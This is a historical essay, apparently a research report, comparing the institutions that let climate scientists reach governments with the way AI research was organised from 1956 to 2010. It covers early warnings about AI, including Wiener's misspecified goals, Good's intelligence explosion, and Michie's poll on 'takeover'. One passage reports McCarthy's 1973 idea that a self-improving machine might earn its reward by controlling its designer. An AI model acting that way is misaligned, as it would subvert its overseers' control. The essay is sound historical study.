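The ozone treaty also made UNEP, under Mostafa Tolba, a plausible organiser of an agreement on climate. Hecht and Tirpak write that the long debate over CFCs had taught the American public that people could damage the whole planet's atmosphere. They say it had also strengthened environmental groups and allied the EPA with the State Department, and that this alliance later helped to create the IPCC. Both were EPA officials when they wrote this, so they had some reason to emphasise their agency's part, but Agrawala also describes the two agencies as sympathetic to a treaty.

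The ozone hole matters less to this explanation than the treaty. British scientists reported the thinning over Antarctica in 1985. By Hecht and Tirpak's account, an American expedition confirmed it some months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on CFCs in September 1987. By the time of that confirmation, the WMO had asked for a climate panel. The hole probably made the public more worried about the atmosphere, but the treaty had already given Tolba his opportunity.

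### What research bodies had to gain

In a passage that Franz quotes, the environmental policy scholar Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen credits the success of the 1985 warning to "a formidable alliance of experienced research managers and influential institutions". On this view, concern about climate served the interests of research bodies and environmental agencies, which could expect more money and a larger role.

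They did gain both. US federal spending on carbon dioxide and climate passed $20 million a year in 1984 and exceeded $1.5 billion ten years later. After the Vienna Convention, UNEP had a role as a treaty broker and wanted to keep it.

But a benefit that came later does not prove a motive, and research bodies wanted money in 1980 just as much as in 1985. If funding had been the main aim, the cautious advice of 1980 would have served it better, because it was limited to proposing an international research programme. A treaty might have moved attention and money from research to energy policy.

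Institutional interests also worked against the warning. In the early 1980s the Department of Energy was preparing its own assessment and competing with the Villach organisers for many of the same scientists. Its officials tried to promote that assessment at Villach, with little success. Agrawala suggests that resentment over this was one reason they later insisted on government experts. Boehmer-Christiansen's approach therefore helps explain why particular agencies took the positions they did, but it does not show that the science was wrong, since a laboratory may benefit from a correct result.

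### A compromise in Washington

Agrawala explains the second effect, the creation of an assessment body. After Villach, Tolba wrote to the American Secretary of State, George Shultz, urging the United States to act. The National Climate Program Policy Board, made up of federal agencies, discussed the reply in 1986 but could not agree on what to say.

Most of the agencies opposed negotiating a treaty. The Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. Senior officials in Ronald Reagan's administration thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive measures. The EPA and the State Department liked the idea of a treaty but suggested that governments first assess the science together.

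With an intergovernmental assessment, the Department of Energy would have official experts in the process, opponents of regulation could "buy time", and supporters of a treaty could hope that the assessment would prepare the way for one, as a joint assessment had for ozone. American representatives then promoted the idea at the WMO. Both the WMO and the United States also wanted to stop Tolba from controlling the climate issue as he had controlled ozone. He had offended several Latin American allies of the United States during the ozone negotiations.

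Countries other than the United States also wanted governments involved. Zillman reports that many delegations at the WMO's 1987 Congress asked the organization for authoritative information about climate change. Bolin argued that developing countries did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policy-makers had taken no part. De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Origin and Design*, recognise this need for credibility but conclude that American politics seems to have been decisive in the choice of an intergovernmental design. That seems right, because a wish for wider participation could also have led to a larger and better-funded group of independent scientists.

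Weart (2013), in *Creating the IPCC*, also stresses the wish for control but gives a different trigger, the Reagan administration's fear of more strong statements from independent scientists like those at Toronto. The dates do not fit, because the WMO's Executive Council had asked for an intergovernmental body a year before Toronto. Weart also says that scientists dominated the conference, but by Franz's count, 103 of the 341 participants were physical or social scientists and 138 were politicians, ambassadors, officials or advisers. The fear may well have been real, but in 1986 it must have concerned statements like the one from Villach. Toronto could at most have strengthened support for a panel that was already taking shape.

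Haas later came to see the IPCC in much the same way. By Hughes's account, he thinks that the epistemic community had pushed climate up the political agenda too quickly for governments' comfort, and that they created the panel to regain control over the scientists and the diplomacy. Haas and Paterson therefore draw nearly opposite conclusions from the same institution. Some later events support Haas. With the United States in the chair, the working group on responses became a place to argue that further action was not urgent. In 2002 the George W. Bush administration opposed a second term for the IPCC's chairman, Robert Watson, because he had advocated action on climate, and Watson lost the vote. (Many members also felt that it was a developing country's turn.)

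But government control did not silence the IPCC, as some officials may have hoped it would. Governments approve its summaries line by line, which makes it harder for them to dismiss the contents afterwards. The first scientific assessment, in 1990, confirmed the basis for expecting warming, and Hecht and Tirpak say that it set off treaty negotiations. By then, the Americans who wanted a delay had gained about three years.

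### The summer of 1988

In June 1988 a heatwave struck the United States, and the upper Midwest had its worst drought in 50 years. James Hansen of NASA told a Senate committee he was 99 per cent certain that the warmth of the 1980s was due to greenhouse gases, not chance. So many journalists came to the Toronto conference that the organisers had to add press rooms. In September George Bush, then running for president, promised to counter the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect".

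Drought had brought climate to the UN's attention in 1974 too, and in both years the weather drew more publicity than any scientific finding. The climatologist Stephen Schneider complained that most of the stories in 1988 contained very little science. But the heat that year cannot explain why governments founded the IPCC, because they had decided to do so a year earlier. American politicians had also taken an interest before then. In June 1986 a group of senators that included Al Gore asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence, and in 1987 Reagan signed a law requiring the EPA and the State Department to develop policy options.

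The attention also had a limited effect on policy. As president, Bush signed the UN climate convention in 1992, but his negotiators had refused any binding emissions targets, largely because of the expected cost.

### What the earlier programmes contributed

The IGY and GARP both helped to get governments' attention, but by 1985 neither was necessary for it. The scientists at Villach would still have had proof that carbon dioxide was rising if it had come even ten years later. Bolin and Döös used their experience from GARP in preparing the Villach assessment. Neither programme contributed to the heatwave, the ozone treaty or Tolba's ambitions.

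The strongest evidence for GARP's influence is the design of the IPCC. Döös had worked with the intergovernmental panel for GARP's global experiment. In 1987 he was at the US National Climate Program Office, where he, Alan Hecht and others drafted one of several American plans for what became the IPCC. Döös proposed an "Intergovernmental Panel on the Assessment of Climate Change", modelled on the GARP panel, and governments adopted the name without "the Assessment of".

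This link rests on what Döös told Agrawala ten years later, and Agrawala warns that much of the drafting remains obscure. It is still the most direct connection between either programme and the IPCC. But the American agencies wanted an intergovernmental body anyway, so GARP gave them a convenient model for something they would probably have created without it. The panel's broad scope came partly from N. Sundararaman, an American scientist on loan to the WMO who had worked on a large federal study of climate impacts in the early 1970s. He helped draft the 1987 resolution and argued for covering the effects of climate change as well as the science.

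The WMO was closer to being necessary, because the compromise required a host whose members were states and whose staff understood the atmosphere, and few other organisations qualified. John Houghton and Yuri Izrael, who led the working groups on science and impacts, had both long been active in the WMO. But the WMO was founded before the IGY, so neither programme created it.

The IGY was almost irrelevant to the IPCC's design. Governments paid for the IGY, but ICSU ran it through committees of scientists, an arrangement that the advisory group of 1986 resembled more than the IPCC did. De Pryck and Hulme nonetheless cite a historian who calls the IGY the first large example of intergovernmental cooperation in research and a model for later efforts.

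Both programmes were close to irrelevant to changes in policy. Agrawala argues that the evidence for greenhouse warming in 1985 was at least as strong as the evidence on ozone when governments signed the Vienna Convention, and probably much stronger than the evidence on acid rain when they signed a treaty on air pollution in 1979. Influential governments already wanted agreements on ozone and acid rain. No such group existed for climate, because limiting carbon dioxide might mean rebuilding the energy supply of most economies. Clearer evidence of the danger could not lower the cost of replacing coal.

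The IPCC probably affected policy indirectly. Jean Ripert, who chaired the treaty negotiations, told Agrawala that because the panel was intergovernmental, many officials had learned about the problem and become more willing to negotiate. If he was right, GARP may have helped slightly to bring about the 1992 convention by influencing the panel's design.

### The United States in 2026

The United States did more than any other country to shape the IPCC. On 7 January 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum directing federal agencies to leave 66 international bodies and agreements, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026). In *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy*, Stiell (2026) replied for the convention's secretariat that the United States had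 been "instrumental in creating" the convention.

Leaving the convention takes a year. The US gave notice on 27 February 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), so it remains a party until 27 February 2027. Its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty under the convention, took effect in January 2026. American politicians are still divided, much as federal agencies were in 1986. In November, 18 members of the House of Representatives went to the UN climate summit in Türkiye to press for renewed cooperation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

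The IPCC has no formal procedure for leaving, because any member of the UN or the WMO may take part. A government that wants to leave stops attending, nominating authors and paying. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the US withdrawal, the United States missed an IPCC session for the first time in March 2025 and missed another that October. It has provided about $67 million, or 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history, but paid nothing in 2025. Even so, 55 people writing the next reports work at American institutions, and universities and charities are raising money for their travel.

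The memorandum does not list the WMO. This fits Edwards's idea of infrastructural globalism, in which countries come to depend on a shared system. A government that left the weather network would lose data its forecasters need every day, while one that leaves the IPCC mainly loses its say over the wording of reports it can still read. The administration may have had other reasons for leaving the WMO off the list, and its review of international organisations continues. But the difference suggests that the observing network is much harder for governments to leave than the assessment body.

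Membership of the climate convention did not commit the United States to lower emissions either. *UN projections say world is losing ground* (Borenstein, 2026) reports UNEP's finding that American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, 70 per cent of the combined increase in countries where emissions grew. UNEP now expects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if countries keep their promises. That is 0.1°C more than it projected a year earlier, partly because the United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement.

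The governments that still attend the IPCC cannot agree on its work either. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October session in Addis Ababa describes how they failed for a sixth time to set dates for the next reports. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among those wanting the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions to appear only after the UN's 2028 review of climate action. The chairman, Jim Skea, suspended the talks without a timetable or a budget for the rest of the cycle.

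## How AI research was organised from 1956 to 2010

No programme brought the world's governments together to study AI. But European governments jointly funded computing research, including AI, from 1984, and a group of states that began working together after the 1982 Versailles summit were still cooperating on robotics 25 years later. These arrangements complicate the claim that warnings about AI went unheard because the field had no IGY or GARP, although neither was much like GARP, partly because AI researchers had little need to work with other countries.

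### Foundation grants, military money and conferences

In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer of work on machine intelligence. The organisers wanted to bring American scholars together to draw up a research agenda. The foundation's officers were sceptical, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), and one pressed McCarthy and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories to invite a wider range of people. The foundation eventually gave $7,500, mainly for the academics' salaries and expenses, and companies paid for their own researchers. The group met in the summer of 1956, a few months after Revelle and Suess had asked the American IGY committee for money to study carbon dioxide.

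The US military was already funding some of the work. The Air Force paid for most of the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and a colleague that proved theorems in logic. In 1957 McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started an AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology after a verbal agreement with Jerome Wiesner, who ran a military-funded laboratory there. He gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and in return they supervised some of the laboratory's graduate students. Four years later Wiesner, by then Kennedy's science adviser, endorsed the plan for worldwide cooperation on weather. He had been able to support the AI project from one laboratory's budget, but no single laboratory could have funded a study of the whole atmosphere.

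Funding for AI research grew sharply after 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened an office for computing. Everett, in *A Protean Technology*, dates the agency's work on AI from 1963. One of its first large grants went to Project MAC, also at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI. This was roughly $770,000 each year, or a hundred times the Dartmouth grant. The office's first head, J.C.R. Licklider, justified the spending by arguing that AI was a key to better military command systems. Even so, for the first ten to fifteen years the leading researchers felt free to choose their own problems.

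From the 1960s to the 1990s, DARPA provided most of the American funding for AI. A few universities and institutes received most of the early money and did not need to agree on a common plan. The National Research Council notes that the US government had no single framework for funding computing research and left that funding to separate agencies.

Researchers from different countries began to meet regularly in 1969, at the first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Washington. The conference was held every two years, and the 1975 meeting was in Tbilisi, in the Soviet Union, so the Cold War did not keep the two sides entirely apart. Participants came to present papers, not to represent states, so although the conference could spread a new method quickly, it could not commit a government to do anything. The WMO's Congress could do so by adopting an observing plan. The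 International Federation for Information Processing, founded in 1960, also brought together national computing societies rather than governments.

### Four programmes in competition

Governments began to plan AI research on a large scale only around 1980, mainly to help their own industries. Japan was first. In 1979 a committee under its Ministry of International Trade and Industry started to plan the computers of the 1990s. All 22 members of the main committee came from Japanese companies, universities and institutes. JIPDEC, a non-profit body for promoting computing, served as the committee's secretariat. JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) describes machines that would understand speech, pictures and everyday language and draw conclusions from stored knowledge. The planners hoped that the project would let Japan contribute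 more to the world and give the country "bargaining power".

Japanese planners presented the Fifth Generation project to foreign researchers in Tokyo in October 1981. It began the following April with 40 researchers on loan from industry, according to Gaines in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, and cost more than ¥50 billion over the next decade. Gaines writes that the announcement shocked Western computer scientists, partly because AI had had so little standing until then, and that other countries soon funded "responsive competing activities".

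Britain's response was the Alvey programme, named after the engineer whose committee proposed it. A British delegation had gone to the Tokyo conference to explore working with Japan, but concluded that Britain would do better to copy the approach than to join. Lord Trefgarne announced the programme to the House of Lords in April 1983, as Hansard's *HL Deb 28 April 1983 vol 441 cc1063-9* (1983) records. It was to spend £350 million over five years on four subjects: software engineering, chips, communication between people and machines, and "intelligent knowledge based systems", which meant AI. The government would pay for all £50 million of the universities' work and half of industry's £300 million, about £200 million in total.

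Alvey's committee wanted the government to pay 90 per cent of the cost of some industrial projects. Ministers refused because they thought a firm that paid only a tenth might do research for its own sake and never turn it into products. One peer suggested working with the Japanese on particular projects. Trefgarne answered that the government did not envisage this under its present plans but did not rule it out for the future. The programme was planned to end in June 1988 (Keliher, *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, 1987) but continued until 1990.

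The United States announced its Strategic Computing Initiative in autumn 1983. DARPA spent about $1 billion on it over ten years, on top of its usual computing budget (Roland and Shiman, 2002, *Strategic Computing*). The agency wanted machine intelligence for military use and planned to demonstrate it first in a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. An American defence agency could hardly have opened such a programme to Soviet scientists, as GARP's planners had opened theirs.

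ESPRIT, the European Communities' programme for information technology, is the strongest counterexample to the claim that AI had no intergovernmental research. It began in 1984, and its first two five-year phases had a budget of 4.7 billion ECU (the forerunner of the euro). Robrock, in *EC Research Funding in Robotics*, reports that half came from the Communities and half from the participating organisations. The programme brought about cooperation between states that had previously done little research together. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, recalls that before the Tokyo conference European companies had almost no contact with universities in other countries, and thinks the Japanese project's main effect abroad was to change how governments organised research.

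ESPRIT had far more shared funding than GARP ever did, but it was open only to one side of the competition. Its first aim was to give European industry the technology to compete in the 1990s, mainly against American and Japanese rivals. In GARP, the countries with most reason to distrust each other sent ships to the same ocean. ESPRIT also divided its money among 648 projects, each with its own partners, while GARP's participants all worked on a single plan for observing the atmosphere. Even within Europe, governments kept their national programmes. In answer to a peer's question, Trefgarne said that none of the Alvey money would support ESPRIT.

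### What the founders wrote about danger

The planners of the Fifth Generation project wanted future computers to be capable of "preventing the danger of a runaway computer", according to the official summary in JIPDEC (1982). This modern-sounding phrase comes from a passage on reliability. The planners expected breakdowns to do more damage as society came to depend on computers, so they wanted machines that could detect and repair their own faults. They listed two remedies, devices to prevent malfunctions and "improved machine intelligence", so they expected greater intelligence to make computers safer.

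Japan's planners also gave some thought to the effects on society. The contents list of Moto-oka's *Fifth Generation Computer Systems* shows that Hajime Karatsu, a director of an electronics company, gave one of the opening papers at the Tokyo conference, on social needs and the computer's impact. The conference also included a panel discussion on impact, and when the project began, Karatsu chaired its sub-committee on social needs. That sub-committee could have studied hazards, but the needs the planners named at the outset were higher productivity in farming and services, success in international trade, saving energy and coping with an ageing population. In the full report of 1981, the chapter on impacts takes up about three pages and the research plan more than fifty, which left little room for a study of risk.

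The British statement of April 1983 mentions only one threat, overseas competition. The peers who questioned Trefgarne asked about training, small firms, trade unions and the security of work done by multinational companies, but none asked whether the technology might be dangerous. ESPRIT's three aims were basic technologies for industry, cooperation between European firms, and international standards. Strategic Computing belonged to one country's defence department, so its managers had no duty to tell other governments what they concluded about hazards.

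Officials looked at the effects of automation within their own countries. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, for instance, published *Exploratory Workshop on the Social Impacts of Robotics* in February 1982. Two of its four background papers had productivity or competitiveness in their titles, which suggests that these were among legislators' concerns.

### Robotics after the Versailles summit

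The best candidate for an AI equivalent of GARP came from a meeting of heads of government. At Versailles in June 1982, President François Mitterrand of France presented a report on technology to the leaders of the seven largest industrial democracies. *Drawing on the Immense Resources of Human Intelligence* (1982), a passage of the report published by the G7 Centre, calls for cooperation to keep progress from bringing unemployment and recession, as it had in the past. In another part, also published by the G7 Centre, Mitterrand suggested methods that the seven could borrow, including networks for distributing weather data and the "world weather program".

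The leaders set up a working group of officials from the seven countries and the European Communities, which first met that August and reported in January 1983. A copy of its report survives in the Reagan Library's *WHORM Subject File Code* (2022), a scanned White House folder. The group praised the IGY as an example of successful cooperation and noted that the Antarctic Treaty had followed from it. The officials who designed this cooperation therefore had the IGY as a model, as well as the weather programme, which Mitterrand had pointed out to them.

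They proposed 18 joint projects, on subjects from nuclear fusion to fish farming. Each was supposed to involve several of the countries, fall within the public sector, offer a major advance if it succeeded, and possibly interest developing countries. France and Japan led the advanced robotics project, and the United States agreed to take part. By October 1983 the participants had held several meetings to settle its scope.

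This became the International Advanced Robotics Programme, which lasted much longer than the planned length of any of the four national and European programmes of the 1980s. A US grant record on Grantome shows that it had 16 members in 2007, when its Joint Coordinating Forum was due to meet for the 26th time, in San Diego. At these meetings each member country described its main research, and experts held workshops on particular problems. The workshop planned for San Diego was about how people and robots can share control of very difficult operations. The organisers expected its results to influence research agendas around the world, but the United States paid for the meeting with an ordinary research grant, and the members mostly exchanged information about work they were doing anyway.

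The programme aimed to develop machines that could replace people in "harsh, demanding, or dangerous environments", such as a damaged reactor. Engineers who design such machines have to think about accidents, and the workshop on shared control probably dealt with some of them. But the programme presented robots as a way to protect people, so it was an unlikely place to ask whether advanced AI might threaten them.

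The working group came closer to that question in another of its 18 projects, a British-led one on public acceptance of new technologies. The plan called for lessons from earlier inventions, ways of involving the public in decisions, and "assessments of the future impact of new technologies". This could have given governments a shared study of hazards, including those of computers. But the group, while conceding that some opposition to new technology might be justified, also wrote of helping the public overcome its "natural fear of technical change". It wanted to understand public attitudes so that the seven countries could get the most benefit from their inventions.

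The project soon stopped being international. Britain held one meeting, in June 1983, and then decided to fund the studies itself. An American progress report that October concluded that the other summit countries had almost no role left. The same working group had asked governments to agree on common guidelines for testing the safety of new biotechnology products, so its members were open to joint work on safety. But they had in mind foods and medicines that regulators already had to approve, whereas in 1983 no ministry had to approve an AI program before anyone could use it.

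The White House welcomed the report for its emphasis on technology as a key to competitiveness and growth (Reagan Library, 1983). When the leaders met again at Williamsburg in May, they spoke of encouraging both advanced technology and public acceptance of it.

### AI research and GARP compared

AI research had some version of most of GARP's features, but no single body had them all.

| Feature | GARP | Nearest equivalent in AI research before 2010 |
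|---|---|---|
| Shared data | Readings from the whole atmosphere, which common centres checked and combined | Collections that one laboratory could assemble and others could copy |
| Common standards | The WMO's codes and observing hours | Standards for industry, one of ESPRIT's three aims |
| Standing scientific committee | Joint Organizing Committee of 12 scientists | The robotics programme's Joint Coordinating Forum |
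| Official delegates | Intergovernmental panel for the global experiment | Member countries in the robotics programme |
| Pooled money | Very little, since governments mostly lent ships, satellites and staff | About 2.35 billion ECU from the European Communities for ESPRIT's first ten years |
| Quantity measured over decades | None of its own, because the carbon dioxide record continued separately | Number of components on a chip |

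ESPRIT had a large common budget but did not include the United States and Japan, probably the two most important countries for AI at the time. The robotics programme included both countries but had little money. Neither programme had the Soviet Union as a founding member, whereas Soviet scientists had helped to plan both the World Weather Watch and GARP.

The last row needs some explanation, because computing did have a long and reliable record of growth, and anyone who wanted an alarming curve could have found one in the industry's own figures. Gaines reports that the number of gates, or basic switches, on a chip doubled every year from 1959 to 1973 and about every eighteen months from then until 1984. That makes about 21 doublings, an increase of more than two million times in 25 years. Over a similar period, the carbon dioxide in the air rose by less than a tenth.

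But nobody could say what the curve meant for intelligence, let alone for danger. Climate scientists could use climate sensitivity to turn a rise in carbon dioxide into an estimate of warming. The estimate was uncertain, but it let officials ask how much warming to expect and roughly when. AI had no such figure, because researchers did not agree on a unit for intelligence and doubling the number of gates did not double a program's ability. An intergovernmental programme could have paid people to look for a measure, but it is far from certain that they would have found one.

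### Why AI researchers could work alone

Meteorologists needed readings from other countries to forecast the weather in their own. No European government could put weather stations on another country's islands without its consent.

An AI researcher needed a computer, some colleagues and a problem. The Logic Theorist took its theorems from a book by two British philosophers that anyone could buy. Later researchers needed a great deal of data, but they could gather it themselves. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that American university researchers released in 2009, was far larger than anything the Dartmouth group could have used, yet one team assembled it from pictures on the internet. Other laboratories could copy it and use it for years without any government's help, whereas a weather forecast needs new readings from abroad every day.

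Governments do research together to share costs as well as data. European states built the CERN physics laboratory because particle accelerators cost so much, and the Versailles working group expected the next generation of accelerators to cost more than any single country could afford. AI research did not become that expensive before 2010. The working group did argue that tight budgets made cooperation more sensible, and Trefgarne said of the Alvey programme that the task was beyond any single enterprise. But Japan, Britain and the United States each paid for a programme of their own, and ESPRIT's members could have done the same on a smaller scale.

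The early AI laboratories relied on one government's money, as GFDL did, so in that respect they looked more like GFDL than like the World Weather Watch. But GFDL needed other countries' observations to check its results, whereas AI researchers could test a program by running it.

Governments also had more to lose from sharing AI research than from sharing weather observations. Soviet reports of the wind over Siberia improved American forecasts without making Soviet forecasts worse. But a British firm that gave a new chip design to a Japanese competitor might lose its market, and a government that shared military software might lose an advantage in war. The Versailles working group wanted a freer exchange of ideas and researchers, but its report also told governments to control the transfer of technologies with military significance.

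## Does the missing programme explain the missing hearing?

By the mid-1980s several governments were paying for large AI programmes, and officials from seven industrial democracies were cooperating on robotics, yet hardly anyone used these arrangements to warn about advanced AI. This is awkward for anyone who thinks the warnings went unheard because AI research had no IGY or GARP. That explanation depends on four premises:

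- Climate researchers had standing channels to governments through their programmes.
- AI researchers had no such channels.
- Enough AI researchers held a concern worth sending.
- A channel would have carried it.

The two programmes only partly explain how climate researchers got a hearing from governments. In the 1980s the researchers reached governments mostly through the WMO and UNEP, which neither programme had created, although Bolin and Döös had gained much of their experience in GARP. By that standard, AI researchers lacked a permanent organisation of states at least as much as they lacked a research programme.

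### Friends in government

AI researchers had no such organisation, but some of them knew powerful officials. Jerome Wiesner, who gave McCarthy and Minsky the first room for their AI project, was President Kennedy's science adviser by 1961. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) describes ten men who met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in June 1972 to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. One had spent five years at ARPA, and another had experience with the Japanese ministry that later started the Fifth Generation project. The organiser, Donald Michie of Edinburgh University, later sought help from Shirley Williams, a British cabinet minister.

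The British government had also just received an expert review of AI, submitted in 1972 by the mathematician James Lighthill. He recommended moving money from robots to biomedical and industrial uses. He was judging whether the research deserved funding, not whether it might become dangerous.

AI researchers therefore had access to governments but no standing channel. A personal contact is useful only while that person holds office, whereas the WMO's Congress meets every four years regardless of who is in power. Even so, a group determined to warn a government in 1972 could have found someone to tell.

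### Wiener's argument and Good's

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned about automation in a lecture to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959. The published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), begins with the problem of speed. People can in principle understand any machine they build, but perhaps not until long after it has acted. Learning makes this worse, as with a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice, using tactics the programmer had not foreseen.

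People can stop a machine in time only if they know that something is going wrong. If the machine works too fast for that, their only protection is to have given it the right goal at the start. They had better be sure, Wiener wrote, that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His example was a learning machine that controls nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the scoring rules of those games differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points in a war the country did not survive.

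I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing and Michie on breaking German codes, added a second argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Muehlhauser (2016), who collected early forecasts for an American charity, reports that Good thought such a machine would more likely than not be built before 2000.

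Both arguments still seem sound, but neither gave an official much to act on. Wiener would not guess when a computer would play master chess, though friends had told him it would take 10 to 25 years. He ended by asking people to use their imagination. Keeling's first paper on carbon dioxide, published the same year, was no more of a call to action, but it contained a number that other people could check.

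### What computer scientists said in 1972

*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), an article in Nature, gives broader evidence of what the field believed than the views of two eminent mathematicians. It reports a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Michie asked them how many years it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human, and when the research would produce important industrial applications and contribute to the study of the brain. He also asked whether success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life or cause it to waste away, and how great the risk was of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines.

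Twenty-seven per cent of respondents expected human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent later. Most thought success would enhance human culture. About half of those who answered the question on takeover called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that the article says little about method and leaves it unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. Powell's archival work largely settles that point, because it shows that Michie had already given the same questions to the group at Villa Serbelloni, on the first day and again on the last. But Michie did not explain how he chose the 67 or say how many answered the takeover question. If all did, about 33 saw more than a negligible risk.

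The answers are also hard to interpret because a risk of "ultimate" takeover has no date. Someone who expected it in two centuries could call the risk substantial and see no reason to write to a minister. Still, when about half of those who answer see a real risk of losing control to their field's own products, the field has a concern worth passing on. The third premise was more plausible in 1972 than the field's later reputation suggests.

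Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) followed with a larger study, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*. They listed hypothetical products of AI research and asked experts in the field when each would reach the prototype and commercial stages, and whether its applications were possible and desirable. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see what the others said and answer again. The study began from the view that machines were still far from human thought, and Powell quotes its "strong mood of optimism".

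Firschein and colleagues also printed a table of forecasts for human-level machines, which some later lists treat as a separate survey. AI Impacts says the table appears to reuse Michie's data. The two publications therefore contain only one known poll on takeover. The next expert survey Muehlhauser found on the date of human-level AI was from 2005.

### Why the Serbelloni group sent no warning

The meeting of ten men at Villa Serbelloni is the closest thing to a direct test of whether AI researchers would have used a channel to governments. The men had useful contacts and five days to talk, and they drew up a list of dangers that is still relevant. They feared that people might lose control because they could no longer understand complex systems, and that computers might help "political megalomaniacs" or make it easier to watch, persuade and coerce a population. They also feared "international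 cut-throat competition in machine intelligence", nearly ten years before Japan's announcement started such a competition.

They then signed a conclusion that called for no action and said machine intelligence needed more time to develop. McCarthy, who attended as an expert speaker, thought it "too early to speculate".

Powell calls this excuse disingenuous and blames both threats to funding and the researchers' faith in their work. Michie's papers support the funding explanation. In April 1971, his plan for the meeting covered only threats, including unemployment and military dangers. By the time the group met, Michie's laboratory was about to lose money because of Lighthill's review, and the agenda gave benefits and risks about equal space.

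The charge fits McCarthy less well. He expected AI to help people compare policies, so waiting for better AI made sense to him. By 1973 he had described how a machine that improved itself to earn a reward might get it more easily by controlling its designer than by pleasing him. But he thought existing efforts were too primitive to be dangerous, and he was right. Michie's laboratory, for example, was then working on programs that stacked rings on pegs.

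This counts against the fourth premise in two ways. The group could have sent a warning but decided not to. A government programme might also have made the group's members even more cautious, because it would have given them more funding to lose. AI researchers who told their sponsors that the work was dangerous could expect cuts, whereas concern about climate could bring weather services money and new duties.

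### The panel of 2008–09

By 2009 a channel to governments might have carried the opposite message. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the field's long-term future with Bart Selman as co-chair. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including leading researchers such as Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. After months of discussion, they met at Asilomar in California in February 2009.

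The AAAI panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control, according to its interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). One of the panel's three groups suggested telling people outside the field how unlikely such outcomes were and turning their attention to nearer problems. If the panel had been reporting to governments, it would have reassured most officials.

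The members did want more research on understanding and verifying what complex programs might do. They also foresaw criminals or hostile governments using software that learns about its victims, and advised working on defences before there was evidence of such attacks. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", a term Good had introduced 44 years earlier.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalls that the warnings came from outside AI and that researchers found them too alarmist. By the time he made the slides, many had changed their minds. The main reason he gives is that, after more than fifty years, machines had begun to see and hear because neural networks finally had enough computing power and data. He adds that researchers had not predicted this and that many had moved away from neural networks.

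Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traces that long-running study back to the panel. But the panel's answer on the third premise was clear. Support for sending a warning seems to have been weaker among leading researchers in 2009 than in the 1972 poll.

### How other scientists were heard

Biologists got a hearing much faster, and without an international programme. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, and asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee. Biologists met at Asilomar in February 1975 to discuss safety, and in June 1976 the NIH issued rules for the research it funded.

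The AAAI panel chose Asilomar partly in memory of that meeting, but Horvitz and Selman stress that the biologists had to deal quickly with a sudden new ability, while progress in AI had been gradual and somewhat disappointing. Selman later added that the biologists' experiments had posed an immediate risk to the people doing them, which laboratories could reduce by physical containment. Software was harder to restrict, because a program that recognises faces, for example, has many uses.

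Berg's group had a channel of a kind in the NIH, which funded much of the research and could attach conditions to its grants. Scientists who had a definite hazard, a practical remedy and a funding agency that could impose it therefore did not need an international programme. AI researchers had such an agency in ARPA, which could also have attached conditions to its grants, but they had no definite hazard or practical remedy.

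Nuclear physicists reached governments by a different route. The first Pugwash conference met in a Nova Scotia village in July 1957, the month the IGY began. A businessman paid for 22 scientists, including Americans and Soviets, to discuss nuclear weapons as private individuals. Many had advised their governments and could report back informally. Wiesner went to the Moscow meeting of 1960, shortly before he joined Kennedy's staff. Historians usually give Pugwash some credit for the test ban treaty of 1963, though governments had been negotiating one since 1958.

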